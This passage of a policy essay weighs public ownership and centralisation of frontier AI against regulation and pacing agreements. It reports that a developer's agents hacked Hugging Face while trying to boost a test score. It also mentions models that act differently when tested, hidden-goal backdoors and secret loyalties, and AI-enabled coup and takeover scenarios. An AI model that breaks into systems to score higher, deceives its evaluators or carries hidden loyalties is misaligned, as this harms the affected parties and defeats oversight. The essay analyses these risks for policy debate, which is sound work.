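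Opponents could cite Granite City too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that a government that shares in profits "inevitably" ends up directing companies. "Inevitably" is too strong, since governments have taxed profits for a century without running most of the businesses they tax. When the US Treasury owned most of General Motors after the 2009 rescue, it promised to vote only on major matters, and it sold its last shares in 2013. But it had forced out the chief executive as a condition of the rescue. A government with votes can hold back from directing a company, but the US Steel case shows that it may not want to.

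Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object to both Trump's and Sanders's ideas. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026), they fear that regulators would be lenient with companies the government partly owned and that officials would favour those companies when awarding contracts. They also worry that the government could influence what chatbots tell people, or obtain users' data it could not otherwise get.

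They add that nobody can yet tell which AI companies will last, and recall that Yahoo once seemed to have won in web search. This is a good objection to buying into only one or two companies, as a deal with OpenAI alone would do. It applies less to the Sanders bill, which would take the same share of every company above the threshold. But the threshold would give a start-up's founders and investors good reason to keep it small, because if its receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million, it would owe half its stock.

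Wilkins and Tucker accept that a future administration could misuse the government's votes, for example to enrich the president's family. They want Congress to supervise the voting, as it supervises regulators. The Sanders bill offers some protection, because the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The leaders of the majority party in each chamber would draw up the lists of nominees, although the bill's sponsors describe the lists as bipartisan. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could fill four seats with its own members and choose the other three from people it found agreeable.

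The bill's competition rules could also prevent the commission from using its votes where they might do the most for safety. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that a single owner with seats on every AI company's board could lead them all to behave alike. The bill tries to prevent this by forbidding the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. But if the commission thought a new kind of model too dangerous to release, blocking it at only one company could let the others release it and take that company's customers, while blocking it at all of them might break the rule.

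## Would one state-run project make advanced AI safer?

A centralised project would leave no rival company in the United States to release a model the government had blocked. Its supporters also argue that it could pause whenever its models looked dangerous, and that a state could guard model weights better than any company.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down

Two developers might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each would still have a reason to continue whatever the other does. Continuing lets a developer take the lead if its rival pauses and avoid falling behind if its rival doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies.

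In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's safety policy had already allowed for this pressure by letting the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

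Companies have nevertheless paused on their own. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. By early September, Anthropic had paused some training too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A company can therefore pause some work after a public scandal while its rivals continue, but stopping for a year while they catch up is much harder.

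### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Hadshar and Davidson call their paper a rough research note and conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad.

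| Factor | Effect of having one project | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Probably less | Regulation might reduce it anyway, and competition can also reward safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear | The US lead might grow, but China might speed up in response |
| Theft of model weights | Unclear | The weights would be harder to steal, but thieves would try harder |

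Hadshar and Davidson were most confident that a single project would reduce domestic racing, though they thought the effect might be small. Teams inside one project could still race each other. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products. Competition encourages safer products only if customers can tell which ones are safer. They can easily notice when a chatbot gives bad advice, but not when a model behaves well only while its developer is testing it.

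The pressure to race China depends on the size of the American lead, because a country that is far ahead can pause for longer without being overtaken. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that the leading American developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China.

| Arrangement | How long the leader can pause before a rival catches up |
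|---|---|
| Several American developers with no common limit | 3 months |
| Several American developers under a binding limit | 9 months |
| One project, whose pooled chips add 3 months to the lead | 12 months |
| The same project, if China's response removes 5 months | 7 months |

In this example, one project always allows a longer pause than unrestricted competition does. It allows a longer pause than a binding limit would only if pooling chips adds more to the lead than China's response takes away. Hadshar and Davidson expected the race with China to intensify, because centralising would probably prompt China to speed up its work and try harder to steal American model weights. They also thought bureaucracy and less innovation might slow the American project, and that China might try to disrupt it, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

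A longer lead helps only if the government is willing to use it to slow down or stop. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find that politically difficult. This is a realistic worry, since one of the best-known official proposals for centralising, made in 2024 by a commission that advises Congress on China, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project carried on after American investigators found, in late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

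A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson thought centralising would do more to protect model weights from criminals than from China, which has far greater resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

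According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels for model weights defined by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the top two are meant to resist hostile states. Reaching those could require staff to work in windowless rooms without personal phones and submit to checks on their finances and foreign relatives. American companies generally cannot turn away foreign applicants for security reasons unless the government requires it. Belfield expected companies to accept such security measures only if their competitors had to do the same.

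This is a good argument for compulsory security rules, but a weaker one for public ownership. American defence companies already do classified work under rules like these while remaining private. Better protection against spies also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which came from a developer's own models.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it, but would still need reason to believe that one project would do so. They also assumed that regulating several Western projects was "pretty feasible". That looks optimistic, since two years later Congress still hadn't passed a binding federal safety law for advanced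 AI.

### How a centralised project might be designed

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, and asks instead how to make a government project safer if it did. The project would have to stop at several checkpoints:

- before training begins
- after the main stage of training
- before staff use the model in their own work
- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power

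At each checkpoint, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The next step would then need approval from a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal authority, so its votes would bind project leaders.

Any member of the technical staff could also order an immediate stop to a training run, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff who thought the project was taking too much risk could use a formal dissent process, in which someone else would present their case so that they could remain anonymous. The design also includes separate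 teams to audit the project, follow rival countries' progress and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

The safety case is the weak point. American nuclear regulators can ask reactor designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a very advanced AI model, which might behave differently when it recognises a test. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that developers cannot yet make full safety cases for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. The design would therefore depend on leaders willing to stop when the evidence was inconclusive and China was catching up.

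Few of these features require state ownership. Congress could make private developers submit safety cases, protect dissenting staff and stop at checkpoints. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that under a single project, no careless domestic rival could gain by ignoring its limits, but a law covering every American developer could achieve the same thing.

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He ranks it against a private project and a national one on seven criteria, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

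| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people can accept the process as fair, and its benefits spread widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure: thieves cannot take the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: nobody uses a model until tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: no race encourages shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: other states have less reason to threaten conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
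| Hard to misuse: those in charge cannot easily turn AI against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible: it could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. If every criterion counts equally, the private and national projects tie at 16 points and the allied project scores 10, which is much better because lower is better. But the allied project ranks last on feasibility, and its rankings on the other six criteria matter only if it gets started.

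Belfield gives practical reasons for including allies. They could share the cost, and they control much of the chip supply chain, including the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC. A government that had to share its plans with allies would also find it harder to hide a training run or prepare a surprise attack, which might reassure China. He expects the US government to make the final decisions. Allies could raise concerns or leave, but unlike the members of Intelsat, they probably wouldn't have votes. He compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

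Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot project and absorb the remaining private and national projects only in its fourth stage, if all went well. Until then, it would be one more developer of frontier AI. It could set an example of careful testing, but the companies would still be racing one another and perhaps the partnership.

### The danger of training advanced AI in secret

A government that centralised AI development to keep it from China would probably classify much of the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He feared that a leading developer would use AI to automate its own research and hide the resulting systems from the public, possibly with the government's help.

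His first objection is that secrecy makes it harder to prevent loss of control. If few people know what a system can do, only a handful of safety experts can look for signs that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Those experts may share blind spots and will be under pressure to keep up with rivals. Scientists outside the project cannot correct mistakes they don't know about. His other objection is that secrecy would let a small group make decisions affecting everyone.

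Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public what their most advanced systems could do, what goals those systems were meant to have, and why the developers thought them safe. Developers would not have to publish model weights or training methods. Critics might reply that even news of a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo expected rivals to race hard anyway. He also thought China would learn of a breakthrough even if the American public did not, just as Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from most of Congress.

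Secrecy is a concern with private companies too, but a government can imprison people for revealing classified information, and a sole project has no domestic competitor that might find the same flaw and publish it. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation that other developers could learn from. A classified project might have hidden the whole incident.

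Secrecy can also make an arms race worse. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to American fears in the 1950s of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but few people had the information to challenge the claims. A secret AI project that overestimated China's progress could likewise take risks to win a race it was already leading comfortably.

### Could agreed pacing or regulation work without ownership?

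On 12 September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies publicly supported slower development. Amodei (2026) set out the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by the Hugging Face break-in and by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. By "pacing" he did not mean a halt. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. His plan had three steps:

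- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check compliance.

Within hours, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the statements were just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

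Anthropic committed to the first step straight away and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step is legally harder because an agreement between competitors to limit what they develop could break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. But officials have used that provision to increase supplies, including those of medical equipment in 2020, so using it to limit progress would be unusual.

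*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other obstacles, including the companies' pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. Amodei also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. A state-run project would face the same limit.

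Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when he proposed slowing it. A slowdown could help the leader keep its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits, though it does not make Amodei's warning false.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It was voluntary and created no binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

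In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to call for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the best practices Anthropic hoped its rivals would copy were "woefully inadequate". He agreed, however, that states should stay free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause.

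By early December, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Rules on release | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes, on growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop models |
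| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | No direct limit |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the safety benefits of a centralised project. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. If the centre applied the same limit to every American developer, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. The government would gain this authority without buying any shares. A rule that covered only the release of models would do less, because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

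Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the government had already intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Several states have also passed frontier safety laws, and none of the three bills would override stronger state rules.

Aviation shows that competing private companies can be very safe under strict rules, but also that regulation can fail. Huamani and Chan quote Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they go years without a crash. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which Boeing had developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The regulator then grounded the model for 20 months without taking over Boeing.

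An owner can monitor a project more easily than a regulator can, although giving outside evaluators employee-like access would reduce that advantage. But an owner that also judged safety would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. Foreign inspectors might find a single site easier to monitor under a treaty, and Belfield hopes his partnership could eventually serve that purpose. However, governments can begin talks while development stays private. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

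The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a developer almost immediately. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. A centralised project would probably be no faster, since Congress would have to authorise it and the government would have to combine the companies' staff, models and data centres. If Amodei's estimate is right, only the emergency orders could be ready in time.

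## Could a public body build and run advanced AI?

A government that wanted its own advanced AI could take over a company that already makes it or build a public service from scratch. A takeover would bring working models, paying customers and experienced staff, if the staff stayed. A new service would start without these, but it would not put a working company at risk.

### What a takeover cannot capture

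The state could seize a company's model weights, its offices and any data centres it owned, but not what its staff know, much of which is tacit knowledge that has never been written down. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a leading developer for a few years, explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* why this matters more in AI than in steelmaking. Nobody has a complete recipe for training a leading model. Researchers choose many settings by judgement, trust that the results of small experiments will hold at full scale, and sometimes cannot explain why a training run succeeded. Someone with only the weights could run the model but might not be able to make a better one.

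The staff are also free to leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and jhallard reports that a surprising share of the most important researchers already have $10 million or more. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within a week. A government that took over Anthropic while OpenAI and Google stayed private could face the same threat from its staff.

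Seized weights would lose value quickly. jhallard expects a model to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months and, within a year, perhaps behind what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. How much this matters depends on the use. A model that sorts benefit claims could stay useful for years, but one used to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks has to compete with whatever the enemy is running.

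jhallard imagines how a takeover might unfold by degrees. The government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without some of its refusals. The company complies but takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers resign. Investors take fright, so the government guarantees the company's computing bills in return for board seats. Security clearances and reporting rules then slow the work further, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

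jhallard expected even the threat of government control to frighten investors. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 despite its dispute with the Pentagon, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The government never made Anthropic retrain its model, so the part of jhallard's story about resignations remains untested.

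The staff's bargaining power may not last. As AI does more of the coding and research, a company depends on fewer people, and governments have long experience of pressuring a few executives. jhallard therefore thinks a government might gain more by waiting. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers, but it is less clear whether it can replace the judgement of their best researchers.

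### Ways to keep the staff

A government can own a laboratory without employing the people who work there. Contractors have run American nuclear sites this way since the 1940s, and they still run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Their employees are not civil servants, so the main federal pay scale, which stops at about $200,000, does not apply to them. But the government caps the amount of each salary it will reimburse at well under $1 million, which is low by the standards of leading AI researchers.

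Congress could allow higher pay. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity corporation, has paid its chief executives millions of dollars a year. Such exceptions are politically fragile. In 2020 President Trump demanded that the Authority pay its chief executive no more than $500,000. The cost of higher pay would be bearable. If a public laboratory paid 1,000 researchers an average of $5 million each, it would spend $5 billion a year, or about 7% of what Anthropic now spends. But private companies provide much of this compensation in shares, which an agency could not offer.

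Another approach is to change only who controls the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines the government taking just the founders' special share and the stock that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), neither carries any claim on profits. Porcaro therefore thinks the compensation might be far below the company's market value, though a court might distrust such a novel method. Employees would keep their managers, projects and ordinary shares. But Porcaro warns that engineers could leave, and their shares would give them a reason to stay only while other investors believed the government would let the company grow.

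### Turning failed companies into agencies

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier criticised Senator Sanders's plan for public shareholdings, but they support a takeover in some circumstances. Their August 2026 piece, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes that the two companies become government agencies if investors abandon them. They expect this could happen because a new model costs a great deal and loses its value within months. The best models also behave alike, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away similar ones soon afterwards. They favour a takeover in that case because many people rely on the products and because they think the companies' scientists are too useful to the public to lose.

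Their plan would divide each company in two. One part would develop models and products under congressional supervision, much like a national laboratory. The other would run the computing as a public utility, like water or electricity. Local or regional bodies would own it and sell its services nationwide, and regulators would balance user charges against the need to pay for new equipment. The agencies would take no advertising, train only on properly licensed data, and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence.

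The computing half of the plan does not suit Anthropic well, because the new utility would take over rental contracts but few data centres. Regional ownership might also make it harder to reserve enough chips in one place for a large training run.

Pay is a problem for the laboratory half. Schneier and Sanders want salaries in line with the civil service and accept that dissatisfied researchers may leave. But most of the national laboratories they admire pay their scientists outside the civil service scale. After a crash in AI shares, fewer companies might be able to offer higher salaries, though Google and Meta still could, because they can fund AI research from advertising income.

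The two companies' finances have diverged since August. The table takes Anthropic's figures from Nolan and OpenAI's from *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which drew them from newspaper reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% on the second | A yearly rate of $50 billion at the end of November, flat for two months |
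| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion from its share sale in November | Difficulty completing a $20 billion private round |

Anthropic does not meet the condition. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price by 4 December. But its position is not secure. Its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet them only if sales keep growing.

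OpenAI is closer to meeting it. AI shares fell in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). If losses continued at the third-quarter rate, $20 billion would cover them for about four and a half months. But investors who hesitate over a price have not rejected the company, and OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its advertising business was growing rapidly.

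Schneier and Sanders do not define when the market has rejected a company. A fall in the share price would be too early, because a company can lose most of its value and still pay its bills. Waiting for bankruptcy would let the government get the company cheaply, but it might be too late, because the best researchers would probably have left by then. The government could reduce the risk of losing them by preparing a law and a pay scheme in advance, although doing so might alarm investors and hasten the failure.

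One of the proposal's own premises also weakens the case for a takeover. If rivals really give away models almost as good as Claude, the public could use those without taking over Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders could answer that a public agency would be more open about its training data and more responsive to voters. That is a reason to want a public laboratory, but not necessarily to build one out of two failed companies. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* argues more simply that if taxpayers rescue the industry after a crash, they should own it.

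### The case for a public option

The best-known American case for building public AI from scratch is *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. It proposes that the government build its own data centres, hire its own staff, organise public data for training and train its own models, offering services alongside private ones. It also proposes regulating private AI companies like utilities, for example by separating chipmakers and cloud companies from model developers.

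Sitaraman and Pascal's main argument is that a public service would make the government less dependent on private suppliers. A government that relies on one or two suppliers may have to pay whatever they charge, and a supplier could withhold something vital because its owner disagrees with government policy. Even if officials seldom used the public alternative, staff who had built AI themselves could tell whether a contractor's price was fair. The two also expect companies to neglect work with little profit in it, such as safety research or better services for veterans.

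They found existing American programmes too small and too dependent on business. A pilot scheme to give researchers computing power relied partly on donations from the large AI companies, and a Defense Department platform ran on a private cloud. Joel Dodge's companion proposal, in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would use the Defense Production Act to acquire a public cloud.

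Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on supercomputers for a government laboratory and on AI infrastructure for industry, annotated the paper by Sitaraman and Pascal line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood calls staffing the biggest obstacle and says the "more affordable mission-driven staff" that Sitaraman and Pascal hoped for do not exist in AI. Lockwood argues that the government would have to pay some staff more than the president to compete with industry. It would also need a clear purpose and a workplace that rewarded good work, which Lockwood doubts the civil service can provide.

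Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre if Congress failed to pass a budget. The federal shutdown of late 2025 lasted 43 days. If it had idled 100,000 AI chips worth $2 an hour each, it would have wasted about $206 million. Congress could avoid this by funding the data centre several years ahead or by letting it support itself through fees, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does.

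Lockwood recommends the partnerships that already build the government's supercomputers over a fully public system. Contractors run the laboratories, technology companies supply the machines, and everyone can use and improve open-source software such as PyTorch, which developers use to train many of the leading models. The national laboratories have kept their expertise for decades, which answers the complaint that outsourcing always drains the government of expertise.

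Some of Lockwood's other points now look weak. Lockwood doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a disagreement with the government. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms came close to what Sitaraman and Pascal had feared, though the Pentagon had other suppliers. Lockwood also thought the companies guarded their models at least as well as the government guards classified data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the low security levels Belfield reported.

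Sitaraman and Pascal's argument is weakest on cost. They answer the objection that public AI would be too expensive by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and other past successes, but they give no estimate. Lockwood points out that when the government developed nuclear weapons and landed people on the Moon, it had no commercial rivals bidding for the same staff.

### What public laboratories have built

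Switzerland has tried something close to the Vanderbilt plan. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of language models that anyone may download and use. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the larger model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and the smaller has 8 billion. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They used up to 4,096 chips on Alps, a public supercomputer that was then among the ten fastest in the world.

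The team followed stricter rules on data than most companies. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect their content, and also removed older copies of those sites. They used a training method that stops a model from memorizing passages word for word, which worked even on texts the model had seen 128 times. They published the weights, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check each stage of the work.

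In the team's own tests against other open models, Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual benchmarks, and it beat some models whose developers had published only the weights. It was much less capable than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before. For example, it could not handle images.

Training such a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token, according to a standard rule of thumb. For Apertus that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The table shows estimates from the same rule for two earlier publicly backed models and one of Meta's.

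| Model | Main backer | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Volunteers using a French public supercomputer | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Abu Dhabi's government | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus, 2025 | Swiss public universities | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

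The Swiss model Apertus was trained with a sixth of the computing Meta had used a year earlier, and it would fall below the Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

Apertus both supports and limits Lockwood's argument about staff. Its core team had 17 members, most of them at EPFL, so a public institution can evidently find enough skilled people to train a respectable model. Lockwood's test was harder. It required a government laboratory with one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers to finish training a trillion-parameter model. The Swiss had such a machine and finished training, but their model was a fourteenth of that size.

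The project also supports the claim that public laboratories will do work that companies neglect. The team prepared extra training material in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak, and tested the models in African languages that developers of open models had apparently never considered.

Schneier and Sanders name Spain and Singapore as other countries with public AI laboratories. Spain's ALIA model of 2025 has 40 billion parameters, while Singapore's laboratory has mostly adapted companies' open models to South-East Asian languages. None of these public laboratories has caught up with the private leaders, even in open-weight models, the best of which came from Chinese companies in late 2026. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists three ways governments have invested in AI other than a public option: paying companies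 to provide it, linking existing institutions in a network, and merging state and corporate interests.

### How large is the gap in money?

Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, or $70 billion a year at that rate. Except for total US research spending, the public figures below come from plans that governments announced in 2024 and 2025, so they indicate scale rather than current budgets.

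| Spender | Amount | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all operating expenses | $17.5 billion in one quarter | $70 billion |
| US government, research in every field | $200 billion a year | $200 billion |
| US Department of Energy's proposed AI initiative | $455 million requested for one year | $0.5 billion |
| Canada's plan for AI computing | C$2 billion over five years | $0.3 billion |
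| India's national AI programme | 104 billion rupees over five years | $0.25 billion |

Anthropic, at its rate of spending, would use up the Department of Energy's request in less than two and a half days. In February 2025 the European Union announced a larger sum, a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Even if governments provided all of it and spent it in a single year, they would be spending at about a third of Anthropic's rate.

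The comparison exaggerates what a public laboratory would need. Anthropic's expenses include $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and much of the rest is spent on answering customers' requests. Those customers paid the company $17 billion in the same quarter. A government that took over Anthropic and kept its customers would have to cover only the gap between expenses and revenue, at least until it had to renew the data centres. A new public laboratory would have to spend heavily for years before it could attract such income.

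Running an AI model costs much less than continuing to develop leading ones. Schneier and Sanders note that public supercomputing centres in Switzerland, Spain, Singapore, Germany and Australia already let people run AI models. A government could offer a similar service nationwide with the best open-weight model available, which would be only months behind the leading models, and would not have to pay to train it. But the government would not know exactly what data the model was trained on, and it would depend on companies, many of them Chinese, to keep publishing new ones.

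## Would state control give one government too much power?

A government that ran advanced AI well might need far fewer people's help to govern. This is a more serious objection to state control than the money a government would waste by running AI badly. Rulers depend on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, a president who controlled it could watch, persuade and coerce the population almost alone.

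Events in South Korea in December 2024 showed how much it matters that leaders depend on people to carry out their orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. The Assembly voted against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. The Constitutional Court later credited this outcome partly to the reluctance of soldiers and police officers.

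### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, might seize power without such people. It describes three dangers of AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

One risk is that a leader could openly make AI loyal to himself or herself. For example, a country might rush robot soldiers into service during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. An army without those operators would need AI that could refuse unlawful orders, which generals may not want to buy. A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Of the more than 200 coups that succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some used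 only a few battalions and worked because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The head of an AI project could also tell the systems that do its research to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, including those the armed forces eventually use. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, although in 2025 such deception was still crude and easy to discover.

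The remaining danger is that a few officials might keep the most capable models for themselves on security grounds, then use them to break into military networks, plan election campaigns or find loopholes in the constitution. If officers had come to rely on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at the same time that a coup had already succeeded.

Surveillance would require less advanced technology than a coup. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio the United States would need 1.9 million, more than its armed forces have on active duty. AI that can read and summarise messages removes most of the need for those staff. Forethought adds that governments often lack the staff to use all the legal powers they already have. Cheap AI labour would let them enforce minor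 rules against chosen opponents without passing new laws.

A single national project would make all this easier. No outside auditor would understand its models as well as the project itself, and the project could not reliably audit itself if its AI auditors had the same hidden loyalty as the models they checked. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could affect every system they used.

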